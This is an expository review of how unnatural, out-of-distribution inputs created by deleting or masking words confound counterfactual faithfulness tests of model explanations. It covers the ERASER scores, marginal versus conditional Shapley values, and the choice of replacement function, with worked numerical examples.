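# Out-of-distribution edits as a confound in counterfactual tests of model explanations

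## Counterfactual tests of explanations and the problem of unnatural inputs

A counterfactual test checks an explanation of a machine-learning model's answer by changing the input and seeing whether the answer changes. Suppose a model rates a film review as favourable, and an explanation attributes the rating to the word "moving". A tester can remove the word and run the model again. If the rating stays the same, the explanation looks doubtful. But the review without "moving" may be unlike any text in the model's training data, so the new rating may result as much from the unusual text as from the loss of the word.

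### Models, explanations and faithfulness

A text classifier sorts texts into a fixed set of categories, such as positive and negative for film reviews. It learns from examples that people have labelled. For each new text, it gives every category a probability and predicts the one with the highest. A language model learns from a very large body of writing to predict the next word, and it can write whole passages by repeating that step. Developers often build classifiers by fine-tuning a language model, which means training it further on labelled examples. A chat assistant will also classify a review if a user asks.

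Neither kind of model shows the reasons for its predictions, so researchers have devised ways to supply them. Importance scores rate each input word's influence on the prediction. Keeping only the highest-scoring words gives what Wiegreffe and Marasović (2021), in *Teach Me to Explain*, call a highlight. A free-text explanation is written in ordinary sentences and can include information that isn't in the input. One of their examples pairs a sentence about a dog running on a track with a sentence about the same dog running around his yard, and the correct label is "contradiction". A highlight can only mark words in the two sentences, whereas the free-text explanation adds the missing fact that a race track is not usually in someone's yard. The model that made the prediction now usually writes such explanations itself, and Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*,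 call these self-explanations.

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what produced the model's prediction. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separated it from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. They imagined a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Its users would make better decisions because the senseless punctuation highlights would lead them to distrust the wrong answers, even though none of the highlights would reflect how the model reached its answer.

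The distinction matters in practice. American lenders who turn down an applicant must state their principal reasons. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) points out that the rules require those reasons to describe accurately the factors the lender considered, so a reason that merely sounds sensible is not enough.

People cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful by reading it. Jacovi and Goldberg observe that anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not have needed an explanation. They also urge researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, since any explanation simplifies what it explains and a determined critic will always find some input on which it is wrong. Testers can instead examine the model's behaviour, usually by editing the input.

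### The four parts of a test

Every counterfactual test combines an edit, the model's response to it, a claim the tester draws from the explanation, and a score that compares the claim with the response. Shanklin and colleagues give a similar analysis, in which a test consists of comparison inputs, a rule for assessing the model's response to each input, and a rule for combining those assessments into one number.

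The edit is a deliberate change to the input. To test importance scores, the tester usually erases the chosen words by deleting them, masking them with a placeholder symbol, or blocking the model's attention to them (attention is the mechanism that carries information from one word to another inside the model). A replacement function is the rule that determines what, if anything, replaces an erased word. To test free-text explanations, the tester often inserts a word and then looks for it in the explanation. Importance scores depend on edits even when nobody is testing them. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) argue in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* that calling a word important makes sense only relative to another input in which something uninformative replaces it.

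The model's response to an edit may be a shift in probability or a flip, meaning a change in its top answer. A language model can give different answers to the same input on different runs, so one answer before the edit and one after it may differ by chance alone. Herrewijnen and colleagues therefore warn against treating a single run as decisive.

Shanklin and colleagues note that a highlight can be read to mean either that the prediction depends on the highlighted words or that those words are enough to support it. These readings differ whenever a text contains the same evidence twice. Wiegreffe and Marasović give the example of a reviewer who calls a film "extraordinarily horrendous" and then declines to "waste any more words on it". The first phrase is enough to show that the review is negative, but the second phrase still shows that if the first is removed.

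For each reading there is a standard score, which DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, wrote as follows:

comprehensiveness = m(x)ⱼ − m(x ∖ r)ⱼ

sufficiency = m(x)ⱼ − m(r)ⱼ

Here x is the full input, r is the set of words that the explanation picks out, and x ∖ r is the input without those words. The model is m, and j is the category it predicted for the full input, so m(x)ⱼ is the probability that the model gave to its original prediction. The formulas use the same j for the edited text, even if the model now predicts a different category.

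Comprehensiveness is thus the drop in the model's confidence when the important words are removed, and a higher value is better for the explanation. Sufficiency is the drop when only the important words are kept, and a lower value is better. The name can be misread, since a highly sufficient set of words gets a low score. Either score can be negative, which means the edit made the model more confident. DeYoung and colleagues call a negative comprehensiveness score counterintuitive if the removed words really were the reason for the prediction.

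Both formulas need a definite set of words, but importance scores are graded, so a cutoff has to be chosen. DeYoung and colleagues take the k highest-scoring words, where k is the average number that human annotators marked per text in the same dataset. Alternatively, they repeat the measurement with the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent of words and average the results. The cutoff also determines how much text the model receives. In a review of forty words, a sufficiency test that keeps the top 5 per cent leaves only two words as input.

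Shanklin and colleagues show that the two scores can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. An explanation can therefore be called faithful only relative to a particular test. Unnatural text is a separate source of error, and some disagreement between tests would remain even if every edit produced natural text.

### What makes an input out-of-distribution

An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is unlike the model's training data, so the model was not trained how to respond to it. Hase and colleagues define an OOD input as one that is not drawn from the distribution of the training data, or of the fine-tuning data if the model was fine-tuned. For example, a classifier trained on complete reviews was not trained to handle two isolated words or a placeholder symbol that never appeared in those reviews, but it still returns a probability for such inputs. *Local Additive Feature Attribution*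 (2026), a taxonomy of methods for computing importance scores, describes a model's behaviour on OOD inputs as "extrapolation, not interpretation".

Inputs that look odd to a person are often OOD for a model, but not always. Broken sentences look odd to people, but a language model trained on web pages has probably seen many of them. A well-written book review reads naturally, but it may be OOD for a classifier trained only on film reviews. Edits that look trivial to people can also matter to models. Herrewijnen and colleagues stress that changing spacing, capitalisation or punctuation can alter a language model's answer.

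*Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (Arora, Huang and He, 2021) usefully separates strange style from changed meaning by dividing the features of a text into two groups. Background features, such as genre or formality, are statistically independent of the correct label, while semantic features vary with it. The background shifts between film reviews and book reviews, as "book" replaces "movie", but words of praise such as "beautifully" signal a positive review in much the same way. A semantic shift occurs, for example, when a flight-booking system receives a request for meal vouchers, a type of request not covered in its training. The two shifts often happen together.

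Their scheme describes whole collections of text, but it also applies to single edits. A tester who erases "moving" wants to change the content that bears on the label without changing the style, but deletion tends to change both. Style can also bear on the label. If most reviews that broke off mid-sentence had come from annoyed viewers, breaking off would itself be evidence about the label, and a classifier that reacted to it would be using something it had learned.

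Amara, Sevastjanova and El-Assady (2024), in *Challenges and Opportunities in Text Generation Explainability*, note that changing the form of a sentence usually disturbs its meaning as well, which makes the two hard to separate even for a careful editor. Using a language model to make the edits gives smoother text but doesn't remove this difficulty. *RATE* (2024), which presents a method for studying the models that score chatbot replies, warns that a rewrite may alter grammar or tone along with the attribute the tester meant to change.

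### A worked example

Suppose a classifier gives the one-line review "The film was slow but moving" a 0.90 probability of being positive. According to an explanation of this prediction, "moving" was the word that mattered most. A tester tries two edits.

| Text | Probability of "positive" | Fall from the original |
|---|---|---|
| The film was slow but moving | 0.90 | |
| The film was slow but | 0.35 | 0.55 |
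| The film was slow but long | 0.55 | 0.35 |

The explanation's comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.35 = 0.55 with deletion and 0.90 − 0.55 = 0.35 with "long" as the replacement. The classifier, the review and the explanation are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the choice of edit. If positive and negative are the only categories, deletion also flips the prediction to negative, while replacement leaves it narrowly positive. If the pass mark were 0.50, the explanation would pass with deletion but fail with replacement.

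The gap of 0.20 between the two falls measures the effect of the broken sentence only if "long" is a neutral filler, but the word is often a complaint when said of a film. If the classifier has learned this, "long" itself lowers the probability, a neutral filler would have scored above 0.55, and the broken sentence accounts for more than 0.20. If "long" appeared mostly in praise of epics in the training data, the broken sentence accounts for less than 0.20. The second edit is also somewhat odd, because "but" leads a reader to expect a contrast with "slow", and "long" does not provide one.

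### Two routes to a changed prediction, and two wrong verdicts

An edit can change the prediction by altering the input's content or by making its form unnatural. In the example, removing the review's one word of praise also leaves it no longer a sentence, and the tester observes only the combined result. Amara and colleagues write that a sentence cut short by erasure may lie outside a language model's training data, and the model may then behave differently for that reason rather than because important information is gone.

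Careful experimental design does not remove the ambiguity by itself. Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) set out the usual reasoning in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, which is that the edit is the only controlled difference between two inputs, so the tester can attribute any change in behaviour to it. This is sound once the randomness of repeated runs is accounted for, but it attributes the change to the edit as a whole, while an explanation usually makes a claim about the content of particular words.

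One error these tests can make is to fail a faithful explanation. Suppose "moving" really did drive the prediction. A sufficiency test gives the classifier only the word "moving", and a classifier trained on full sentences may be less confident on such an input. The sufficiency score then rises, and the explanation fails although it named the right word. A comprehensiveness test, which removes "moving", can also wrongly fail the explanation. If the classifier tends to predict "positive" on fragments, that tendency partly offsets the loss of the word, and the drop in confidence understates the word's effect.

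The opposite mistake is to pass an unfaithful explanation. Suppose the explanation identifies "was" as important, although the word's meaning had no bearing on the prediction. Deleting it leaves "The film slow but moving". If the broken grammar alone lowers the probability of "positive" far enough, the explanation still gets a good comprehensiveness score.

Free-text explanations are open to both errors. An awkwardly placed insertion may change the model's answer because the text is unnatural, even if the inserted word's meaning played no part. An explanation that omits the word then counts as unfaithful, while one that cites its meaning as the reason might pass. In *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023) acknowledged that something other than the inserted words could change a prediction. They assumed such cases were rare, particularly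 with insertions rather than deletions, and held that an explanation should mention the insertion anyway. Herrewijnen and colleagues note that an unnatural input may also lead a chat model to refuse the task, which reveals little about the reasons for its earlier answer.

Unnatural inputs can distort comparisons between explanations, because there is no reason to expect them to lower every score by the same amount. The explanation determines which words the tester erases, so it also determines how unnatural the text becomes. Removing an adverb often leaves a well-formed sentence, but removing a verb seldom does. Two methods of computing importance scores may therefore receive different marks partly because one favours verbs.

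Researchers disagree about whether out-of-distribution inputs are a true confound. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) argued from work on images, in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, that without retraining the model nobody can tell whether a drop in performance comes from lost information or from a shift in distribution. Hase and colleagues reply that for a single trained model there is no ambiguity about what caused the drop.

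## Whether an unnatural input invalidates a test

### Lost information or a changed distribution

Hooker and colleagues base their argument on an experiment with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. A standard image classifier labelled 76.68 per cent of the unaltered test photographs correctly. When they replaced a random 90 per cent of the pixels with the average colour, its accuracy fell to 0.5 per cent. They then trained new classifiers of the same design on photographs damaged in the same way, and accuracy averaged 63.53 per cent. This suggests that the remaining pixels still held much of the information needed to classify the photographs, which the fall to 0.5 per cent alone would not reveal.

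The damaged photographs therefore still held enough information to label most of them correctly. By this estimate, about 13 points of the original classifier's drop in accuracy come from lost information, and the other 63 come from showing it a kind of picture that wasn't in its training data. A tester who has only the original classifier sees the total drop and can't tell how much of it comes from each cause.

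The division is rough even with the retrained classifiers, because they may rely on different evidence from the original. Suppose the original recognised dogs by the texture of their fur, which scattered grey pixels destroy, and the retrained ones learned to use overall colour instead. The grey pixels would then have removed the information the original relied on. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the model they evaluate after retraining is not the one that produced the importance scores.

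In a smaller experiment, they generated data with 16 features, only four of which carried information about the label, and fitted a linear model. They then removed features in the worst possible order, starting with the 12 uninformative ones. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, so an explanation that ranked the features exactly backwards would have looked good. When they retrained the model, accuracy held until they began removing the informative features.

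Hooker and colleagues count the early fall as a wrong result, but it can also be read as a correct finding about the fitted model. Their recipe for the data adds a shared random disturbance, in different amounts, to all 16 features. A least-squares fit will generally use the 12 uninformative features to cancel that disturbance in the other four, so the model depends on those 12 even though they carry no information about the label by themselves.

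### The reply for one fixed model

Hase and colleagues take the second view in general. They argue that confidence drops simply because the tester replaced some features. Asking what the model would have predicted if the edited input had been in-distribution means asking about a different model, one trained on different data.

This reply is right about the edit as a whole, but a tester can try to separate the effects of content and form without imagining a second model. If deleting "moving" from a review lowers the classifier's confidence, the tester can instead delete an irrelevant word that leaves the sentence equally broken and check whether the same classifier's confidence falls as much. The reply therefore does not remove the ambiguity between content and form, although Hooker and colleagues describe that ambiguity in terms of retraining, which does not fit a test of one fixed model.

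Hase and colleagues think the usual objection to unnatural inputs is too weak, but they offer another, which concerns what people take an explanation to mean.

### Social misalignment

The idea comes from *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), which studies classifiers built in two stages. The first stage selects some words from the text, and the second predicts the label from those words alone. The selected words are a faithful explanation in the sense that the second stage has no other input. But the first stage could select commas for one label and full stops for another, and the second could predict the label from the punctuation. A user would naturally assume that the meaning of the selected words mattered.

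To see whether this could happen, Jacovi and Goldberg trained a separate classifier to predict such a system's decision from the positions of the selected words, without the words. On film reviews with two possible labels, it was correct up to 69 per cent of the time. They note that this shows only that the system could have used the positions, not that it did. They call an explanation misaligned when it conveys information differently from how its users read it.

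Hase and colleagues apply the idea to importance scores. They suggest that people expect these scores to reflect how a model has learned to treat features as evidence for or against an answer. But the model's response to an OOD input also depends on factors set before training, such as its architecture and its random starting weights. If these factors affect the scores, the scores are socially misaligned.

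In their example, someone fine-tunes the language model BERT on a dictionary of single words labelled positive or negative, then measures each word's importance by replacing it with BERT's placeholder symbol, MASK. Every input is one word long, so every edited input is just MASK. A word's importance is the model's confidence in its answer for that word minus its confidence in the same answer for MASK. The dictionary has no entry for MASK, so the labelled data do not determine the model's confidence for MASK.

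Two hypothetical training runs could agree on every word in the dictionary, both rating "superb" 0.95 positive and "dreadful" 0.95 negative, but differ on MASK.

| | Run A: MASK is 0.50 positive | Run B: MASK is 0.90 positive |
|---|---|---|
| Importance of "superb" | 0.95 − 0.50 = 0.45 | 0.95 − 0.90 = 0.05 |
| Importance of "dreadful" | 0.95 − 0.50 = 0.45 | 0.95 − 0.10 = 0.85 |

Judging by the scores from run B, negative words appear to matter a great deal and positive words hardly at all, even though the two classifiers agree on every real word. The order of importance among positive words would still be the same in both runs, because the same constant is subtracted from each of their scores.

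MASK is also less strange to BERT than the example suggests. BERT was pretrained to fill in masked words, which is why Jacovi and Goldberg chose models of this kind for reading partly hidden text. The symbol therefore appeared many times in its pretraining inputs, though among other words and never with a sentiment label. MASK is OOD here only relative to the fine-tuning data.

### If the strange response is stable

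Hase and colleagues argue that random starting states influence explanations, but they do not measure this influence separately. In *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021) compared pairs of classifiers that differed only in the random starting values of the layers added on top of a pretrained language model. They used four pretrained models, including BERT, and four datasets. The two classifiers in a pair gave the same answer to the vast majority of texts. For those texts, they took the top quarter of words by importance score from each classifier and measured the overlap as the number of words in both sets divided by the number in either.

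With KernelSHAP, a method that scores words by hiding many combinations of them, the overlap averaged 65 per cent. Two lists of ten words that share eight overlap by 8/12, or 67 per cent, so the lists typically differed by about two words in ten. Random starting values clearly affect explanations, but unnatural inputs may have little to do with it. The overlap was nearly the same, 68 per cent, for a method that hides no words and uses only how steeply the model's output changes around the original text. Zafar and colleagues mention OOD inputs as one possible cause, alongside repeated evidence within a text.

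If a classifier responded to broken text the same way in every training run, the objection about random starting values would no longer apply. The response might still come from design choices, since repeated runs normally share an architecture and training settings. It might also come from the training data, and there is evidence that this happens.

In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) trained models on eight datasets, with five training runs each, and tested them on increasingly unfamiliar data. Predictions often drifted towards a constant close to the best prediction possible without using the input. For a classifier, that prediction is the proportion of each label in the training data. If 80 per cent of the training reviews were positive, the model would tend to give a very unfamiliar text a probability of about 0.80 of being positive.

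Such a drift would distort a test even though it is stable and comes from the data. Suppose that edits make reviews so odd that the classifier's rating drifts all the way to 0.80 positive. For a review first rated 0.95 positive, confidence in the original answer falls by 0.15. For one first rated 0.95 negative, it falls by 0.75, from 0.95 to 0.20. Comprehensiveness would look far better for explanations of negative predictions, whichever words they named. Stability across runs removes one source of misalignment but leaves the main one, which is that the fall in confidence does not show whether the erased words were evidence.

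It is uncertain to what extent this drift toward a cautious guess occurs in erasure tests. Only one of Kang and colleagues' eight datasets contained text, and it tested shifts between whole collections of product reviews, not deleted words. They also found exceptions to the drift, including inputs designed to fool the model. Hase and colleagues report that a search over possible erasures can readily find ones that instead push an ordinary classifier's confidence close to 0 or 1.

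### The case for using unnatural inputs

A trained model computes an output for every possible input, including inputs nobody would write. On one view, an explanation should cover that whole function, and a test that avoids strange inputs ignores part of it. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that many faithfulness tests assume two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. Under this assumption, a method is unfaithful if it explains two such models differently. But "the same predictions" might mean the same on ordinary text or the same on every string of symbols, and whether a method counts as unfaithful can depend on which is meant. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, found that comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores can rise sharply while a model's predictions and explanations on ordinary inputs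 stay the same.

Researchers have argued this point most thoroughly over Shapley values, a widely used kind of importance score. The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among its players. Imagine the players joining one at a time and record how much the winnings rise when player i joins. The Shapley value of i is the average rise over all possible orders of joining:

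φᵢ = (1/n!) Σ [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

Here n is the number of players, the sum runs over all n! orders, S is the set of players who joined before i, and v(S) is what that set would win by itself. To explain a model, researchers treat the features as players and the model's output as the winnings. Defining v(S) is difficult because a model needs a complete input and S contains only some of the features.

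There are two common ways to fill in the missing features. The marginal version draws them at random from the data, regardless of the known features, while the conditional version draws them only from cases that agree with the known features. When features are correlated, the marginal version can combine values that never occur together. Researchers describe such inputs as off the data manifold, meaning outside the region of possible inputs where real data lie.

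Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, defend the marginal version with a small example, which can be put in terms of a lender. Half of all applicants own a home. Every owner has home insurance and nobody else does. The model outputs 1 for owners and 0 for everyone else, and it ignores insurance. For an applicant with both, the two versions give these values:

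| Features known | v(S), conditional | v(S), marginal |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Owns a home | 1 | 1 |
| Has insurance | 1 | 0.5 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

In the conditional version, insurance raises the expected output by 0.5 if it joins first and by 0 if it joins second, so its Shapley value is 0.25 even though the model never uses it. The marginal version gives insurance 0 and home ownership 0.5. Janzing and colleagues argue that an explanation of an algorithm concerns the causal link between its inputs and its output. Changing one input by hand leaves the others unchanged, whatever their correlations in the outside world, so an explanation should break those correlations too.

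### The case for staying close to the data

The lender example can also support the other side. A second model that uses insurance and ignores home ownership would treat every real applicant as the first model does, but the marginal version would now give all the credit to insurance. The conditional version gives each feature 0.25 for both models. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, regard the marginal result as a serious fault because it lets a developer hide a model's dependence on a sensitive attribute.

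They demonstrated this on census data by training a neural network to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, then adjusting it to suppress its dependence on recorded sex. The adjusted network made the same predictions for 98.5 per cent of the data. Its marginal Shapley value for sex fell to zero, while the conditional value stayed close to that of the original network. The marginal value shows that the adjusted network no longer responds to the sex field. The conditional value shows that its predictions still track sex through other features, which an auditor looking for discrimination needs to know.

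Frye and colleagues also object that models behave unpredictably on inputs unlike their training data. To test explanations, they generated points with 20 features that normally agree with each other. In 1 per cent of the points, the first five features disagreed with the rest, and a model learned to detect these outliers perfectly. A correct explanation of a detection should therefore give those five features the five highest scores. Marginal Shapley values failed to do this in a quarter of cases with the least noise and in two-thirds with the most, while conditional values had a much lower error rate. Marginal values failed because mixing features from two ordinary points often produces a new outlier, which the detector reacts to. Erasing words from a sentence can similarly leave ordinary words in an unusual combination.

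The harm depends on how a model extends what it has learned to unfamiliar inputs. In *Please Stop Permuting Features*, Giles Hooker and Mentch (2019) examined a common method that shuffles one feature's values between cases. They point out that if a model uses both sex and pregnancy, the method will test it on pregnant men. They ran simulations in which they knew each feature's true weight. For two flexible types of model, neural networks and random forests, shuffling ranked two strongly correlated features above others with equal weight. For linear models, it ranked the features correctly, because a straight line continues in the same direction where there are no data. When the features were independent, shuffling did no harm for any of the models.

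### True to the model or true to the data

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that neither version is right in general. For a rejected loan applicant who wants to know what to change, they recommend the marginal version, which is true to the model. They trained a model on real loans, ranked each applicant's features by each version, and set the top features to their average values. The predicted risk of default fell much faster when they used the marginal ranking.

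For the complementary case, they simulated a response to a cancer drug that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, where a scientist wants to find those genes and has little interest in the model. The conditional version, which is true to the data, found more of the 40 because it spreads credit among correlated genes even if the model used only one of them.

The loan result is weaker evidence than it appears. In a linear model, a feature's marginal Shapley value is its weight times its distance from the average, which is how much the output changes when that feature moves to the average. The test made this same change, so the marginal ranking was bound to do well. Both experiments also used linear models, which avoid the erratic extrapolation that Frye and colleagues worry about. The distinction is still useful, and Chen and colleagues think most users of explanations want to know about the model.

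Researchers have not settled on either the conditional or the marginal form of Shapley values. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes the conditional form as standard, while *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026) reports that the most common software packages use the marginal one. In *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) call methods that shuffle features freely flawed because of extrapolation errors. People's expectations do not clearly favour staying close to the data, either. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), analysts rated a variant that ignores all correlations clearest, though people may still misread a clear explanation.

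### When an unnatural edit does no harm

The same problem arises when researchers edit a network's internal activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that even combining parts of two natural states can produce an unnatural one. Suppose the natural states fill a disc of radius r. Combining the horizontal position of one point on the edge with the vertical position of another can give a point r√2 from the centre, which is outside the disc.

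A departure from the natural distribution is called harmless if the later computation ignores it. It is called pernicious if it activates pathways that natural inputs do not, because the network may then produce the expected output by a route it never normally takes. Whether a departure does harm also depends on the claim under test. A change that doesn't affect the final output may still mislead someone studying an intermediate layer. Harmless and pernicious departures are hard to tell apart because, as *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) points out, nobody knows in advance which interventions on a real network succeed for the right reason.

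A sentence can therefore be very odd without invalidating a test. If a classifier's rating does not depend on grammar, deleting a verb changes the rating only by removing the verb's content.

### Which questions oddness confounds

Some testers only want to know how a model responds to a particular edited text. A company whose customers send half-finished messages has good reason to ask this, as does a security team looking for strings that make a filter fail. The oddness of the text does not confound their tests, because they are measuring the response to that text.

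An unnatural input is a confound for anyone asking what a model learned from its labelled examples. Training the model several times will show which part of its response to the input depends on chance, but not which part comes from a shared architecture or a drift towards the most common label. Scientists who want to know which features predict an outcome in the world have even less use for impossible inputs and should stay close to the data. Scores obtained that way may be high for features the model ignores, so they cannot test whether an explanation is faithful to the model.

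Most faithfulness tests are meant to determine whether the content of certain words produced the prediction for an ordinary text. If an edit makes the text odd, that oddness is a confound, even with one fixed model and even if the model learned a stable reaction to odd text. The text's odd form may account for anything from none to all of the measured change in prediction.

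## Deleting and masking words

The method a tester uses to erase words partly determines how odd the resulting text is. The usual methods act at different points in a transformer, the kind of network behind BERT and most current language models. A transformer splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It converts each token into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it, and combines this with a record of the token's position. Attention then carries information between positions in each layer. A tester can cut words from the text, replace tokens, overwrite embeddings or interfere with attention.

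### What the model receives

The table shows how erasing "slow" changes the review "The film was slow but moving", assuming that each word is one token.

| Method | Input after the erasure | What is left of the word |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | The film was but moving | Nothing, and the later words move up one place |
| Placeholder symbol | The film was MASK but moving | A symbol that marks the gap |
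| Zero embedding | Six positions, the fourth filled with zeros | A position with no content |
| Blocked attention | All six words, but no position can draw on the fourth | A gap in the numbering |

Deleting a word moves every later word up one place and may change how the remaining text splits into tokens. Amara and colleagues warn that changing the number or position of tokens can affect an explanation independently of the lost meaning.

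A placeholder keeps the other words in position but adds something new to the text. Some older models have an UNK token for words outside their vocabulary, so UNK indicates a rare word rather than a missing one. Some testers use an ordinary string instead. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, replaced words with "UNKWORDS" when they tested Meta's language model Llama-3.1-8B. Such a model has no special rule for that string, so it processes it as a strange word that keeps recurring.

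Blocking attention hides a word from the model without changing the text. At each position, attention assigns weights that add up to 1 and determine how much information comes from each of the other positions. Hase and colleagues set the weight of an erased token to zero and rescale the rest. If three tokens have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the tester erases the first, the other two weights rise to 0.6 and 0.4. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) uses the same kind of block in large language models because it avoids shifting the remaining tokens and splitting the text into tokens again. The block has to cover every position and layer, or neighbouring words will pick up information from the erased word and pass it on.

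### Placeholders in models that never learned them

BERT's pretraining used the MASK token throughout, but hid no more than about 15 per cent of each text. A sufficiency test that keeps only the 5 per cent of words ranked most important hides the other 95 per cent.

Most chat assistants run on autoregressive models, which learn only to predict the next token from the earlier ones. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) notes that these models have no trained symbol for missing information, and that zero embeddings and padding tokens are out-of-distribution for them. The model it presents is trained by diffusion, filling in masked tokens at every position, so its MASK token comes to represent missing information.

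Testers use placeholders in other language models anyway. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) changes "He is a green hand" to "He is a [MASK] hand" and asserts that this introduces no out-of-distribution artefacts. That could be true only of a model that had learned to treat the symbol as a gap. In *ICE*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) avoided masking in autoregressive models because it produced degenerate outputs.

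### Confident answers to fragments

In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) gave early evidence that models respond badly to fragments. They repeatedly removed the least important remaining word from an input for as long as the model's answer stayed the same. They defined a word's importance as the drop in the model's confidence when that word is removed, and estimated this drop from the model's gradient, which measures how steeply the output changes with each embedding.

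One of their models answered questions about a paragraph of text. Asked "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?", it gave the right answer with a confidence of 0.78. When the question was cut to "did", it gave the same answer with a confidence of 0.91. The sufficiency score of "did" is therefore 0.78 − 0.91 = −0.13. Lower scores are better, so an explanation that named only this word would look excellent.

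Such extreme reductions were typical. Questions about paragraphs and about pictures shrank to an average of 2.3 words. The third task used SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which the first sentence (the premise) may entail the second (the hypothesis), contradict it or do neither. Hypotheses shrank to an average of 1.5 words. People could not match the models on these fragments. Human scores on the paragraph questions fell from 81 to 32 out of 100, and human accuracy on the picture questions fell from 76 to 41 per cent.

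Feng and colleagues attribute this to overconfidence, since ordinary training doesn't train models to give low confidence on nonsensical input. But their procedure searched for fragments that preserved the model's answer, so it shows the worst effects of deletion rather than the typical ones. It also left the paragraph, picture or premise intact, and a paragraph may contain only a few phrases that could answer any question. Some fragments evidently still carried information, since people's accuracy on contradictory sentence pairs fell only from 76 to 61 per cent. The models also predated BERT.

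### Which method does the least damage

Feng and colleagues only deleted words. Hase and colleagues compared deletion with other replacement functions on BERT and on RoBERTa, a later model of similar design. They used SNLI and SST-2, a collection of short film-review extracts labelled positive or negative. They trained ten copies of each model on each dataset, using different random seeds. They then removed a random 20, 50 or 80 per cent of the tokens from the test texts, removing the same tokens with every method.

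They used accuracy as a proxy for how close the erased texts were to the training distribution. They reasoned that if two methods remove the same tokens and one leaves the model less accurate, that method's inputs must be more out-of-distribution.

Blocked attention and MASK did the least damage. Zero embeddings were up to 10.45 points worse than MASK (BERT on SST-2), and deletion was up to 4.72 points worse than blocked attention (RoBERTa on SST-2). A fifth method, which averages the model's predictions over likely words for each gap, was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best method, but this result reflects infilling more than erasure. Training on erased inputs almost eliminated the differences between methods. For models with ordinary training, Hase and colleagues recommend blocked attention or MASK.

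These are the largest gaps, and some comparisons were close. For BERT on SNLI, the best method beat the third-best by at most 1.61 points.

The proxy also relies on an assumption that isn't quite true, that methods which remove the same tokens remove the same information. Suppose the review is "The film was not good" and the tester erases "not". Replacing it with MASK shows that a word is missing before "good". Deleting it leaves "The film was good", which is natural text with the opposite meaning. A classifier would get this review wrong, and under the proxy, the error would count as a sign of odd text.

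The ranking also does not carry over to language models that never learned MASK. Basu and Chakraborty tested seven such models, with between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters, and compared deletion with replacement by words drawn from other texts in the dataset. In each text they kept the 20 per cent of tokens that an explanation ranked highest and erased the rest. They then counted how often the kept tokens preserved the prediction better than random sets of the same size did.

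Switching between deletion and replacement sometimes reversed the result. On sentence pairs, explanations based on attention in a Llama 3.2 model beat the random sets 86.4 per cent of the time with deletion but only 42.6 per cent with replacement. On long film reviews, the same model's explanations did better with replacement, at 91.8 per cent against 71.3. Basu and Chakraborty think this is because deleting most of a long review leaves very degraded text. But gaps this large were unusual. The median gap on short texts was 1.7 points, and the choice of method moved the result across Basu and Chakraborty's threshold for positive evidence in 5 of 28 cases. Replacement also leaves ungrammatical strings such as "gorgeous a seductive an", so a gap between the two methods does not show which result is right.

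### Erasing part of a word

A word need not disappear completely. Zhao and Aletras (2023), in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, introduced soft erasure, which sets some of the numbers in a word's embedding to zero and keeps the others:

x′ᵢ = xᵢ ⊙ eᵢ, with eᵢ ~ Bernoulli(q)

Here xᵢ is the embedding of word i, and eᵢ is a list of random ones and zeros of the same length. The symbol ⊙ means multiplying each number in one list by the matching number in the other. The chance q of keeping a number depends on the word's importance score aᵢ, which lies between 0 and 1. For sufficiency q = aᵢ, so important words stay mostly intact, and for comprehensiveness q = 1 − aᵢ. BERT's embeddings contain 768 numbers, so a word with an importance score of 0.75 would keep about 576 of them in the sufficiency test and about 192 in the comprehensiveness test. Because each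 word is masked according to its score, the tester does not have to choose a cutoff.

Zhao and Aletras checked whether soft erasure improves the tests by measuring diagnosticity, which is how often a test rates a real explanation above random importance scores for the same text. Across BERT and two related models on four datasets, soft erasure raised average diagnosticity from 0.394 to 0.529 for comprehensiveness and from 0.349 to 0.462 for sufficiency.

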